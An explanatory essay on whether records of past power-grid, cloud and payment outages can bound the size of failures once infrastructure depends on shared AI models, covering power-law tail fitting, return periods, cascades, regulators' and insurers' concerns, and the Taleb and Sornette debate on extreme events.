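# Whether past outage statistics can bound failures in infrastructure that relies on AI

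## What it means to bound a failure from past outages

Engineers, insurers and governments estimate the worst failures of power grids, cloud computing and payment systems largely from records of past outages. Such an estimate is a bound, or upper limit, on failure, and it assumes that the future will resemble the record. People disagree about whether that assumption still holds for AI-integrated infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power, cloud computing, payments and transport that depend on AI models or on the data centres that run them.

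A planner at an electricity company with three million customers might have to use thirty years of outage records to state the worst failure to prepare for. In those records, thirty outages each cut off more than 10,000 customers, about one a year, and the largest cut off 300,000. That is only the worst so far, and a storm next year may cut off more. A better answer than 300,000 depends on what the company means by "worst".

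### Three meanings of "bound"

An absolute maximum is a size that no failure can exceed. For the planner it is three million customers, because the company cannot disconnect more people than it serves. Limits like this are safe, but they are usually far above anything on record. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, a study of five US electricity utilities, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) assumed that the largest possible blackout would cut power to every customer for a month, or 43,830 minutes per customer. The largest event in their data came to about 820 minutes per customer. They call the maximum a rough estimate, and they did not derive it from the outage records.

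For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams to withstand the "probable maximum precipitation", in theory the greatest rainfall physically possible at a given place. Real storms have exceeded the estimates. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. It recommended redefining the term as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any one year.

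That replacement is a bound in a different sense, a size that failures exceed with at most a stated yearly probability. For example, under Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, a company must hold enough capital to absorb a loss that has a 1-in-200 chance of arising within a year. Emergency planners use a looser version. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) tells them to prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it describes as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes", so the scenario is not a maximum. Officials judge how likely each accident or natural hazard is over five years and place that likelihood in a broad band.

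Someone has to choose the probability, and a small one can mislead when it applies to many structures. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. The National Academies calculate that if each were built to withstand rainfall up to a level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, roughly two dams a year would fail catastrophically.

The remaining sense is a limit on expected loss, the average harm per year with each possible outage weighted by its probability. Insurers use expected loss to value what they owe. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), the law behind Solvency II, bases that value on a "probability-weighted average of future cash-flows". Companies also use expected loss in investment decisions, such as when they compare the cost of a second transmission line with the expected loss it would prevent. An average does not show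 how bad the worst year could be. A service that loses £1 million every year has the same expected loss as one that loses £100 million once a century, but only the second is likely to bankrupt its owner.

### The exceedance curve and the heavy tail

To estimate any of these figures except the absolute maximum, analysts usually draw an exceedance curve from the outage record. The curve shows the probability that an outage is larger than a given size, so it falls from left to right. The planner's main problem is the right-hand end, called the tail, where the record has few events or none.

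Some quantities have short tails. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, points out that the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times the height of the shortest. The largest American city, by contrast, has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. City sizes roughly follow a power law, and so do the large blackouts in many grid records. For outages above some threshold x_min, the power law is

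P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

Here X is the size of an outage and α is the tail index. If both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line that falls with slope α. A smaller α means a flatter line and more very large events. (Newman and some others quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one.)

Suppose the planner's outages follow this law with a threshold of 10,000 customers and α = 1, a value that Ahmad and Dobson (2025) fitted to one US utility in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*. One outage in ten then exceeds 100,000 customers, and one in a hundred exceeds a million. Each tenfold increase in size makes outages ten times rarer, or a hundred times rarer if α = 2.

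In an exponential tail, each fixed *addition* to the size divides the probability by the same factor. The formula is P(X > x) = e^(−(x − x_min)/s), where s sets how quickly the curve falls. If we set s so that this curve also puts one outage in ten above 100,000 customers, every further 90,000 customers makes an outage ten times rarer, and the chance that an outage exceeds a million is one in a hundred billion. The exponential and the power law agree at 100,000, a size the company has seen about three times, but differ by a factor of a billion at a million. The planner's largest outage, at 300,000, fits the power law better, but a single event is weak evidence for choosing between curves that differ this much.

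A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events become rarer so slowly that they account for much of the total harm. The company has about one outage a year above the threshold. Under the planner's power law, outages of between 10,000 and 100,000 customers disconnect about 23,000 customers in an average year. Outages of between 100,000 and a million are ten times rarer but ten times larger, so they add another 23,000, as does every tenfold step after that. The total keeps growing with each step, so when α is 1 or less, the average size of an outage is infinite unless there is a limit on how large outages can get.

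In practice, an outage can't affect more than the company's three million customers. If every outage that would exceed that number disconnects everyone, the expected loss is about 67,000 customers a year. The thirty years of records give the planner the outage size that has a 1-in-100 chance of being exceeded each year, which is one million customers. The maximum of three million comes from the customer list. The expected loss depends on both the records and the maximum, and it would have been 44,000 a year if the planner had cut the curve off at the largest outage on record.

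For this reason, real data can support one sense of "bound" and not another. In their 2025 paper, Ahmad and Dobson conclude that, with tails this heavy, an analyst can still estimate the loss that events exceed with a given probability, but cannot get a usable average of the losses beyond it. In later work, they found that even with blackouts capped at one month, estimating that average to within about 10% under a power-law tail would require between 18,000 and 370,000 large events. At the rates at which their five utilities log such events, that would take between 450 and 5,000 years of records. The number of years also depends on the choice of curve. With a lognormal tail, which bends downwards, the most urban of the five utilities would need only about twenty years.

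The two engineers extend the line past the largest observed blackout anyway. They think the worst blackout probably hasn't happened yet, and call extrapolation "more reasonable than ignoring" the larger events that the trend implies. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) also treats the fitted trend, if extended, as describing blackouts larger than any yet observed.

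### Return periods and stationarity

Planners often express a yearly probability as a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A "one-in-100-year" outage has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise equates a 1,000-year return period with a yearly probability of 0.001. Two 100-year outages can happen less than a century apart. If years are independent, a thirty-year record has about a 74% chance of containing no 100-year outage, so a record without one is weak evidence that the danger is small.

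All of this arithmetic assumes stationarity, meaning that the process producing outages does not change between the record and the forecast period. The old record will overstate a company's risk if the company has since trimmed the trees along its lines, and may understate it if the company has since connected all its substations to one control program. The problem is extreme for the dam engineers, who have between ten and a few hundred years of rainfall observations but want to know about storms with return periods of 10,000 to 10 million years, in a climate that is changing. The National Academies therefore added the words "for a specified climate period" to the new definition.

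Power distribution networks change fairly slowly, as companies replace equipment and revise procedures over many years. Stationarity is therefore easier to defend for them than for a cloud provider, which can change the software in many data centres within days.

### How one failure becomes many

The size of an outage depends on coupling, the links through which a fault in one system changes the behaviour of another. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon runs for other companies, failed in northern Virginia. The cause was a race condition, a flaw that appears only when automated steps happen in a particular order. It left an empty entry in the directory that other software uses to find the database. InfoQ (2025), quoting Amazon's post-mortem, reported that the automation failed to repair the entry and that services relying on DynamoDB, including the launch of new virtual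 servers, also failed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database errors lasted just under three hours and the whole disruption lasted more than fourteen.

A cascade is a failure that spreads, with each failure making the next more likely. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain caused generators to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and left all of mainland Spain and Portugal without power. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ranks it as Europe's most severe blackout in over twenty years. It was also the first in the continental grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose. An analyst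 with data on every earlier European blackout could have fitted a curve to their sizes, but would have had no example of this mechanism.

In a common-mode failure, several supposedly separate systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, design or error. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. They failed because they all ran the same program, not because one organization's failure spread to the others. A shared flaw can also make a backup less useful than calculations suggest. If a main system and its backup are each down 1% of the time, and their faults are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If one shared flaw causes all the faults, both are down together 1% of the time, so the backup adds nothing. The UK has since put a mass outage of this type on its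 risk register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems among the services such an outage could shut down.

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) uses the term "dragon king" for an extreme event that comes from a different mechanism than the smaller events in the same record, and so is larger than their trend predicts. For example, when a material cracks under load, the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest of them.

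### What AI may change, and where opinions divide

Any of three changes could alter the process that produces outages while the historical record looks as reassuring as before. Many services are coming to rely on the same few AI models, so one flaw could appear in organisations that otherwise have nothing in common. A few providers and data centres run much of the computing, so the loss of one company or site can stop more activity. Software also makes decisions faster than people can check them, which leaves less time to stop a failure from spreading.

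One view is that past outages are still a useful guide, because large outages have followed a steady trend and extending that trend is better than assuming that the worst is over. The opposing view is that AI changes the links between systems so much that a curve fitted to old outages describes infrastructure that no longer exists. An intermediate view is that backups and monitoring will offset the new risks. Similarly, the expert panel on the Iberian blackout responded to a new kind of failure by proposing remedies that, according to ENTSO-E, operators can already deploy.

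The disagreement is partly about statistics, namely how far a fitted tail can be extrapolated beyond the largest recorded outage and how many years it would take to detect a change in the tail. It is also about the record, because operators who stop a disaster early log a small event or none at all. Another disagreement, over whether cloud and AI outages already stop more activity than they used to, is a matter of measurement. The case against relying on the record is strongest if shared models, clustered data centres and automated decisions fail together. The argument for redundancy depends on having backups that do not share the same flaw. Deliberate attacks complicate both arguments, since an attacker can choose a day when the backup is down.

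## The case that the outage record still guides

Power grid researchers have the most evidence for extrapolating from past outages. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) cites more than a dozen earlier analyses of North American blackout records, all of which report a heavy tail.

Carreras and colleagues argue that the tail of the exceedance curve, which shows how often blackouts exceed a given size, is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. A planner can therefore use it to estimate how often very large blackouts will occur, including some larger than any so far. This bounds the yearly probability of such blackouts but doesn't set a maximum size. They accept that the number of blackouts varies over the years, and they don't try to predict when the next one will happen. They consider average blackout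 size too unstable to use at all.

### How researchers fit the tail

The 2016 study used reports that US electricity companies had to file between 1984 and 2006. A company had to report a blackout if, for example, it cut off more than 50,000 customers for an hour. The researchers measured a blackout's size mainly by load shed, the demand in megawatts (MW) that the grid stopped supplying. Companies file these reports quickly, so the researchers replaced the figures for four of the largest western blackouts with ones from later investigations.

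A power law describes only the larger blackouts, so the first step is to decide where the tail begins. If the threshold x_min is too low, the data will include small blackouts that follow a different pattern. If it is too high, few events will be left. For each candidate threshold, the researchers calculated the slope that makes the observed sizes most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate:

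α = n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + ln(x₂/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

Here n is the number of blackouts above the threshold and x₁ to xₙ are their sizes. For example, if three blackouts are 2, 5 and 20 times the threshold, the natural logarithms of these multiples add up to 5.3 and α is 3/5.3, or about 0.57. The margin of error is roughly α divided by the square root of n, so a hundred blackouts give the slope α to within about 10%.

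The researchers then measured the largest vertical gap between each fitted curve and the data, and kept the threshold that gave the smallest gap. Finally, they tested the fit by using a computer to draw many artificial records from the fitted power law. The p-value, p, is the share of these records that miss the curve by at least as much as the real record does. A p below about 0.1 is a sign of a poor fit.

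| Grid | Threshold (MW) | Blackouts in the tail | α | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 850 | 123 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |
| West | 260 | 102 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| East | 245 | 204 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |

With these slopes, a blackout ten times larger is about 14 times rarer in North America as a whole, 10 times rarer in the West and 7 times rarer in the East. The eastern fit failed the test. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of large blackouts in the data, but the eastern tail may also not be a power law. When they measured size by customers disconnected instead, the eastern fit passed, with an α of 0.84. The evidence is therefore stronger for a heavy tail than for any particular slope.

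About a quarter of western blackouts above 100 MW were larger than 1,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues estimate that these larger blackouts together carry about three to twelve times the risk of the rest, depending on how quickly costs rise with size.

Other countries' blackouts have heavy tails too. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) collects published exponents for several of these countries. Converted to α, they are about 0.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 for China.

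### The 100-year blackout

Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), used the same records to ask whether large blackouts had become rarer. They thought this was a reasonable guess because companies had added information technology to grid control over that period. Their comparison is the closest thing in the blackout record to a test of whether new software changes the risk.

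Demand grew over those years, so a blackout in 1984 stopped a larger share of the country's electricity than one of the same size in 2006. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each blackout's size by the ratio of demand in 2000 to demand in the year it happened. A 300 MW blackout therefore counts as 498 MW if it happened in 1984 and 279 MW if it happened in 2006. They also merged duplicate reports (the blackout of August 2003 had six) and left 1998 out of the comparison because most of its records were missing.

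Large blackouts had not become rarer. The median number per year above 300 adjusted megawatts was 11 from 1984 to 1995 and 17 from 1996 to 2006. Excluding blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events, the median rose from 9 to 13. Most of the researchers' tests showed a statistically significant rise, but they declined to conclude that blackouts had become more frequent, partly because companies may have started to report more of the smaller ones.

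They then calculated a 100-year blackout in the way that planners calculate a 100-year storm. The record had 5.3 blackouts a year above 1,000 MW, and the tail above that size had an α of 1.2. The expected number of blackouts per year larger than some size S is therefore

5.3 × (1,000 / S)^1.2

This equals 0.01, or one per century, when S is 186,000 MW. That is about a quarter of peak demand in the continental United States in 2000, and more than three times the largest blackout in the data, the 57,669 MW failure of August 2003. With an α of 1.15 instead of 1.2, the once-per-century size rises to 233,000 MW.

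The formula can be checked against blackouts of a more familiar size. For a blackout that happens once in 23 years, the length of the record, it gives about 55,000 MW, close to the 2003 figure. This is weak support because the 2003 blackout helped to set the slope. The November 1965 blackout is a better check because it happened before the record began. Hines and colleagues put it at 64,000 MW after adjusting for demand, a size the formula predicts about once every 28 years. Two blackouts of roughly this size in about four decades fit the curve well, although starting the count with a famous disaster biases it somewhat in the formula's favour.

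The estimate also depends on the rate of 5.3 large blackouts a year. If that rate doubled and the slope stayed the same, the 100-year blackout would grow to about 330,000 MW. For a reliable bound, planners therefore need an up-to-date count of large blackouts as well as a steady slope. Hines and colleagues similarly state that their calculations assume no new standard or industry change significantly alters the process that generates blackouts.

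### Why the slope might survive technical change

In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) proposed a mechanism, self-organised criticality, that could make future data follow the same straight line as old data. The line alone is not a reason to expect this. Self-organised criticality is the tendency of some systems to drift, without anyone steering them, towards a state in which a small disturbance can set off an event of almost any size. The standard example is a sandpile. Falling grains steepen the slope until some of the sand slides, which makes the slope shallower again, and the sizes of the slides follow a power law.

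In the grid, growing demand corresponds to the falling sand. When the paper appeared, demand was rising by about 2% a year, which pushed lines and transformers closer to their limits. After a blackout, engineers repair equipment, add capacity and change procedures, mostly around the parts that failed. Demand then grows and uses up the new margin. On this account, better technology does not make the grid permanently safer, because operators use the improvement to carry more power.

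One study compared 427 blackouts over 15 years with a simulated sandpile. After rescaling, blackout sizes and sandpile avalanche sizes had nearly the same distribution. Blackout sizes were also mildly correlated over long periods, as in the sandpile. Weather had triggered about half of the blackouts, and excluding those barely changed the distribution, which suggests that the state of the grid matters more than the trigger. But the proposed mechanism was only a conjecture, and different processes can produce the same statistics.

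Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, analysed the same database with four more years of data and concluded that the sandpile was a poor model for the grid. In a sandpile with random triggers, the waiting times between slides have an exponential distribution, but the waiting times between blackouts included too many long gaps for that. Blackouts were also seasonal, with about 30% of them in July and August. Weron and Simonsen disputed the mechanism, but they too found a power-law tail in blackout sizes, with an α of 1.

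In their 2016 reply, Carreras and colleagues argued that the long gaps appear because the rate of blackouts drifts. If blackouts are random but come about every 34 days in quiet periods and every 6 days in busy ones, the combined record will have more long gaps than any single rate would produce. They also argued that waiting times reflect triggers, such as storms and equipment faults, and do not show whether the grid is near a critical state. This answers the objection but weakens the 2004 paper's case for self-organised criticality, which had used exponential waiting times as evidence. They also concede that one part of the process, the rate, is not stationary.

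Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, propose a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. In their model, each point in the network is a city, and generation is spread widely enough that a very large city imports much of its power. If failing lines split the network, the part with the large city has a shortage proportional to the city's size. Suppose one city has nearly all the demand in a six-city network, and a cascade cuts off two of the others. If operators were running the lines at 90% of their emergency limits, the city would lose 30% of its supply (two sixths of 90%).

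According to this account, the slope for blackouts should match the slope for cities. Nesti and colleagues found a slope (α) of 1.31 for US blackouts from 2002 to 2018, measured by customers affected, and the slope for US cities was 1.37, a difference within the margin of error. When they gave the cities in the model similar sizes, the heavy tail disappeared. Upgrading the grid made large blackouts somewhat less frequent but did not change the slope. The main weakness is that the model needs a network of about 10,000 points to produce a power law. A simulation of the German grid, with fewer than 600 points, did not produce one.

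Another rival explanation is "highly optimised tolerance", in which designers place limited protection where they expect faults, and the pattern of what remains unprotected produces the power law. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the power laws still have no full explanation. Their data on failures of single components, such as generators and lines, were mostly random noise with only traces of self-organised criticality.

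### What each explanation implies for concentrated computing

These explanations were not designed for AI data centres or cloud services, so applying them to either is inference. They lead to different expectations.

If self-organised criticality is right, the slope should eventually return to its earlier value after a burst of new demand, because engineers respond to the blackouts that follow. But if data centres raise demand faster than electricity companies can add capacity, the grid could first run unusually close to its limits for years, with more large blackouts than the old record implies. Cloud computing has a similar feedback, since providers keep adding customers and also fix the causes of each outage. Cloud outages might therefore settle into a steady slope too, but the theory doesn't imply that it would match the grid's.

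The city-size account is less reassuring, because it implies that the slope depends on how unequal the loads are and would change if a few data centres came to use as much power as large cities. The change would appear more in megawatts lost than in customers cut off, because a data centre is a single customer. If concentration lowered α from 1.37 to 1.1, the share of blackouts more than 100 times the threshold would rise from one in 550 to one in 160. By analogy, if more businesses moved to the same few cloud regions, the largest cloud outages would grow with the largest regions. Better equipment would make these outages rarer but would not restore the old slope. But an analyst could measure this concentration from customer lists and adjust the curve before any large outage happened.

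Under the theory of highly optimised tolerance, the curve of past outages is most doubtful when faults come from a source the designers did not expect. A flaw in an AI model that many companies share could be such a fault.

### Newer data

The data that Nesti and colleagues studied extends twelve years beyond the older records, and blackout sizes still follow a power law. Whether the slope has changed is less clear. For customers disconnected, the 2016 study found an α of 0.82 in the data up to 2006, so the later figure of 1.31 might suggest that very large blackouts have become relatively rarer. But other researchers had already obtained 1.14 and 1.3 from the older records using different thresholds and adjustments, so the choice of method changes the slope about as much as the passage of time does.

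The resilience measures that Dobson's group published in 2026 deal with this by using one method throughout and recalculating often. They cover local distribution networks, which earlier studies of the transmission grid left out. Ahmad and Dobson found slopes (α) between 0.71 and 1.44 at their five utilities, and formal tests supported a straight-line tail at all of them. Their index adds up the logarithms of the sizes of large events and divides by the number of years. This equals the yearly number of large events multiplied by 1/α, so the index rises if large events become more common or more extreme. Using logarithms reduces the influence of the few biggest events. Estimating the index to within 10% takes about 200 large events, or between one and a half and five years of data. A utility can therefore base its extrapolation on recent conditions rather than on a record that starts in 1984.

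A single slope can hide large differences between causes of failure. In a companion study, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) counted the separate line failures in each large event at one utility in the north-eastern United States. The overall α was 1.3, but it was 0.5 for events caused mainly by weather, 1.03 for those caused by trees and 2.51 for the rest. An event ten times larger is only about three times rarer in the weather group, but more than 300 times rarer in the last group. Only 29 of the 558 large events were in the weather group, so its slope is uncertain. Even so, a cause that rarely appears in the record can produce most of the very largest events. If faults in shared AI models had such a flat tail, the overall slope would barely show it at first. The finding also appears to conflict with the 2004 result that removing weather made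 no difference, although that study covered the transmission grid and measured size differently.

### Cloud and internet services

Evidence that cloud outages have a similar tail is much weaker. An early survey, *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (2013), reported that the durations of the longer outages roughly followed an 80-20 pattern, in which a minority of outages account for most of the total duration. That pattern is consistent with a heavy tail, but it is not a statistical fit.

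Duration may also be the wrong thing to measure. Hines and colleagues found that the sizes of North American blackouts followed a power law while their durations did not, and that size and duration were not correlated. (*The power law character of off-site power failures* does report a power law for how long sites lose their outside electricity supply.) So even with a good fit to the length of cloud outages, an insurer would not know how many customers the worst one would affect.

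Google has more detailed data on its own services. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) compares 55 standard distributions with three years of incidents at services with billions of users, and the beta and wrapped Cauchy distributions fit best. But the study fitted them to the number of outages per day, week or month, which helps on-call engineers but is of little use for estimating how large an outage can get.

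*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest public collection of cloud failure data, drawn from operators' status pages, users' complaints and the number of players in online games. Web services typically went 10 to 100 times longer between failures than the systems in an older archive, which mostly covered hardware and workstations. The median failure lasted at least as long as in the older archive, but failures at the 95th percentile of duration were 4 to 10 times shorter. Part of the difference comes from comparing unlike systems. If the rest is real, the tail of cloud failures has changed a great deal in twenty years. That is good for users, but it is evidence against assuming that cloud services have the steady slope that researchers report for the grid.

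Talluri and colleagues stopped at the 95th percentile because each service had at most a few hundred failures, and higher percentiles would have reflected only the worst one or two. A 100-year estimate depends on those higher percentiles. Sources also disagree about which failures were serious. In the year the researchers compared, Amazon's cloud division reported four major failures, but only two coincided with a surge of user complaints.

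## The case that AI makes the record obsolete

The curves that researchers fitted to past blackouts could be accurate and still mislead planners about the next thirty years, because they describe a period when organisations ran different software and people usually had time to intervene. The argument that AI ends this period comes mostly from financial regulators, AI safety researchers and theorists of extreme events, who rarely discuss outage records. They claim that AI creates new coupling between systems, and any effect on an exceedance curve has to be inferred from that claim.

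### Four ways the tail can change

An exceedance curve can go out of date because outages become more frequent, because its slope flattens, because the largest possible outage grows, or because a new class of event appears. The numbers that follow are an invented illustration. Suppose a grid has five outages a year above 100 MW, and α = 1. The yearly number of outages above a size S is then

5 × (100 / S)^α

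Outages above 10,000 MW occur once in 20 years. The table shows the effect of changing one thing while the rest stays the same. All events in the new class are assumed to exceed 100,000 MW.

| Change | Above 10,000 MW | Above 100,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | once in 20 years | once in 200 years |
| Twice as many outages | once in 10 years | once in 100 years |
| α falls to 0.8 | once in 8 years | once in 50 years |
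| New class of huge event, once in 50 years | once in 14 years | once in 40 years |

The doubling in outages is the easiest change to notice, because the grid soon has ten a year instead of five. A flatter slope leaves that number at five. The new class does not affect smaller outages, and a thirty-year record has about a 55% chance of containing no such event. However, it raises the risk at 100,000 MW more than the other two changes do. If all three changes happened together, an outage above 10,000 MW would occur about once every four years.

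The table does not include any limit on outage size. Suppose the grid could lose at most 30,000 MW, and connecting it to its neighbours raised that limit to 150,000 MW. Outages above 30,000 MW would go from impossible to about once in 75 years. (The straight line alone would give once in 60 years, but the curve must fall to zero at the new limit.) This change could not be predicted from the old outage record, although an engineer could see it on a map of the network. Similarly, if ten banks close their own data centres and move to the same cloud region, one fault can stop all ten banks, where before it could stop at most one.

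### New links between systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are. Faults in these systems combine in ways nobody foresaw, and events follow each other too quickly for anyone to intervene, a property Perrow called tight coupling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the theory to AI and warns that minor failures can combine into a catastrophe "even if individual components appear to operate as intended". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also draws on Perrow, points out that if designers had foreseen a failure, they would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. The next large accident is therefore likely to come from a fault nobody has thought of.

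But this was also true of power grids during the decades when blackout sizes followed a heavy-tailed curve. Perrow's theory implies a change in the curve only if AI makes infrastructure more complex or more tightly coupled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI deployment needs an account of the interactions involved.

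*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes in general terms what could happen when AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, take over work in energy grids, logistics and financial markets. These networks may become larger, because software is cheap to copy, and faster, because agents act more quickly than people. They may also become denser, because a general-purpose agent can work with many kinds of system. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so agents that seem unrelated will often run on the same model and share its flaws. With one update, a developer could accidentally disconnect a vast number of the applications that depend on it.

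The main example of speed in this argument is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that trading algorithms did not start the crash but made it worse. Competition forces traders to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, who therefore struggle to react when something goes wrong.

Hammond and colleagues also ran a small experiment on how errors build up, in which GPT-3.5, now several years old, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions using the original articles, but under 60% after eight rewrites. Each rewrite lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points on average, so testing any single rewrite would have revealed only a small part of the total loss.

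There is less evidence for sudden, network-wide failures. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and that most research on unstable behaviour used simple programs in small, abstract games. They knew of no chaotic behaviour among the most advanced AI systems. Their argument about shared flaws also depends on how often models make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure.

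### Warnings from financial regulators

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) calls some forms of AI "a discontinuity relative to previous modelling technologies". One reason is that an advanced model can keep learning from new data, so its behaviour changes over time. A bank's record of how a model failed last year may therefore be a poor guide to how it will fail this year. In a 2024 survey, about half of responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

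The Bank describes several ways many firms could fail together. If they build on the same open-source component, an unnoticed error could lead them all to misjudge the same risks, much as lenders did before the 2008 financial crisis. If they rely on the same few models to serve customers, an outage could prevent many of them from making urgent payments. This raises the curve's maximum, because a fault that once stopped payments at one bank could stop them at many. The Bank also considers a new class of event, in which trading models learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

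The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, also pointed out that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud infrastructure and pre-trained models. It found this dependence particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce and AI systems lack transparency. An analyst would need these data to adjust an old curve for growing concentration.

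As of April 2026, the regulators' case rested on scenarios. That month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and said the Bank was working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would start to copy one another's behaviour.

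Later statements were more urgent. In August the FSB (2026) reported that its chair, Andrew Bailey, saw cyber risk as the most immediate concern about the most advanced models. He also called for resilience among the technology suppliers that financial firms share. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that by late November the Bank was warning that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash as its use spreads in payments, trading and investment.

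### Insurers' exclusions

AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which cites the Financial Times. The article describes "systemic, correlated losses" as a leading worry in the industry.

Correlation matters because an insurer relies on its customers not all claiming at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never get more than 150. If every loss comes from one flaw in a model they all use, the insurer will typically get no claims for decades and then 10,000 in one year, which could bankrupt it.

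The reasons insurers gave regulators are less specific. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a broad and far-reaching technology and that related claims would probably increase. An increase in claims does not imply a flatter slope or a new class of disaster. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that results from the use of AI in any form, which suggests caution more than a particular theory of how losses will spread. The insurers' requests also concern companies' legal liability, for example for what a chatbot does, rather than power cuts or cloud outages.

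Meanwhile, other insurers have started to sell AI cover. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's. These companies evidently think they can price some of the risk, although an insurer that caps its payouts needs to know much less about the most extreme losses.

### Extremes missing from the record

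*The Fourth Quadrant* (Nassim Taleb, 2008) gives the best-known argument against trusting a quiet record. A farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, and each meal makes the turkey more confident that people care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the farmer kills it. A planner faces the same problem when different curves fit the same outage record but diverge beyond it. Taleb concludes that "the rarer the event, the more theory you need". He reckons it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens every 1,000 days. By the same rule, a planner would need about 300 years of records for a once-a-century blackout, even if the grid never changed.

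Taleb does, however, support curve fitting. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states that past data are a poor guide to future maxima "without some intelligent extrapolation". It recommends estimating the slope by maximum likelihood, as the blackout researchers do, because the slope carries information about large events that have not happened yet. He criticizes planners who build a flood wall only as high as the worst past flood and forget that this flood also broke the previous record.

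Sornette's theory is a more direct challenge to the fitted line. He argues that event sizes follow a power law when a system's parts are weakly coupled or very different from one another. If coupling becomes stronger or the parts become more alike, they start to act together and also produce dragon kings, which lie above the line. Sornette calls extrapolation across such a transition "fundamentally mistaken" and cites an experiment on epileptic seizures in rats. Nine rats received a low dose of a drug that strengthens the coupling between brain cells, and the energies of their seizures followed a power law. Another 19 rats received the highest dose they could tolerate. Their smaller seizures still followed a power law, but they had more very large ones than that law predicts. A line fitted to the first group would have underestimated the worst seizures in the second.

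If many services use the same AI models and respond to each other automatically, they become more alike and more strongly coupled. Sornette's theory gives a reason to expect dragon kings in such systems, but only by analogy, because power grids and payment systems differ from brains. The evidence is disputed even for earthquakes, one of his examples. Some researchers find an excess of large earthquakes on individual faults, while others say the excess disappears when they analyse the whole region together.

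Sornette also shows that a dragon king can go unnoticed when a record splits it into smaller events. The Nasdaq stock index falls by 10% in a day about once in four years. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years, yet markets around the world have had many crashes of that size in recent decades. Similarly, if a faulty AI model stopped fifty companies at once and each reported its own outage, an outage database would contain fifty moderate events instead of one enormous one.

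Taleb thinks extreme events are largely unpredictable and advises people to limit their exposure to them. *Prediction* (2010) presents the dragon king as a "frontal refutal" of that view, because the mechanism behind it can give warning signs. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette instead recommends monitoring how strongly the parts of a system are coupled, and says his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in US house prices. If he is right, measuring coupling directly would improve a bound on failures more than extra decades of outage data would.

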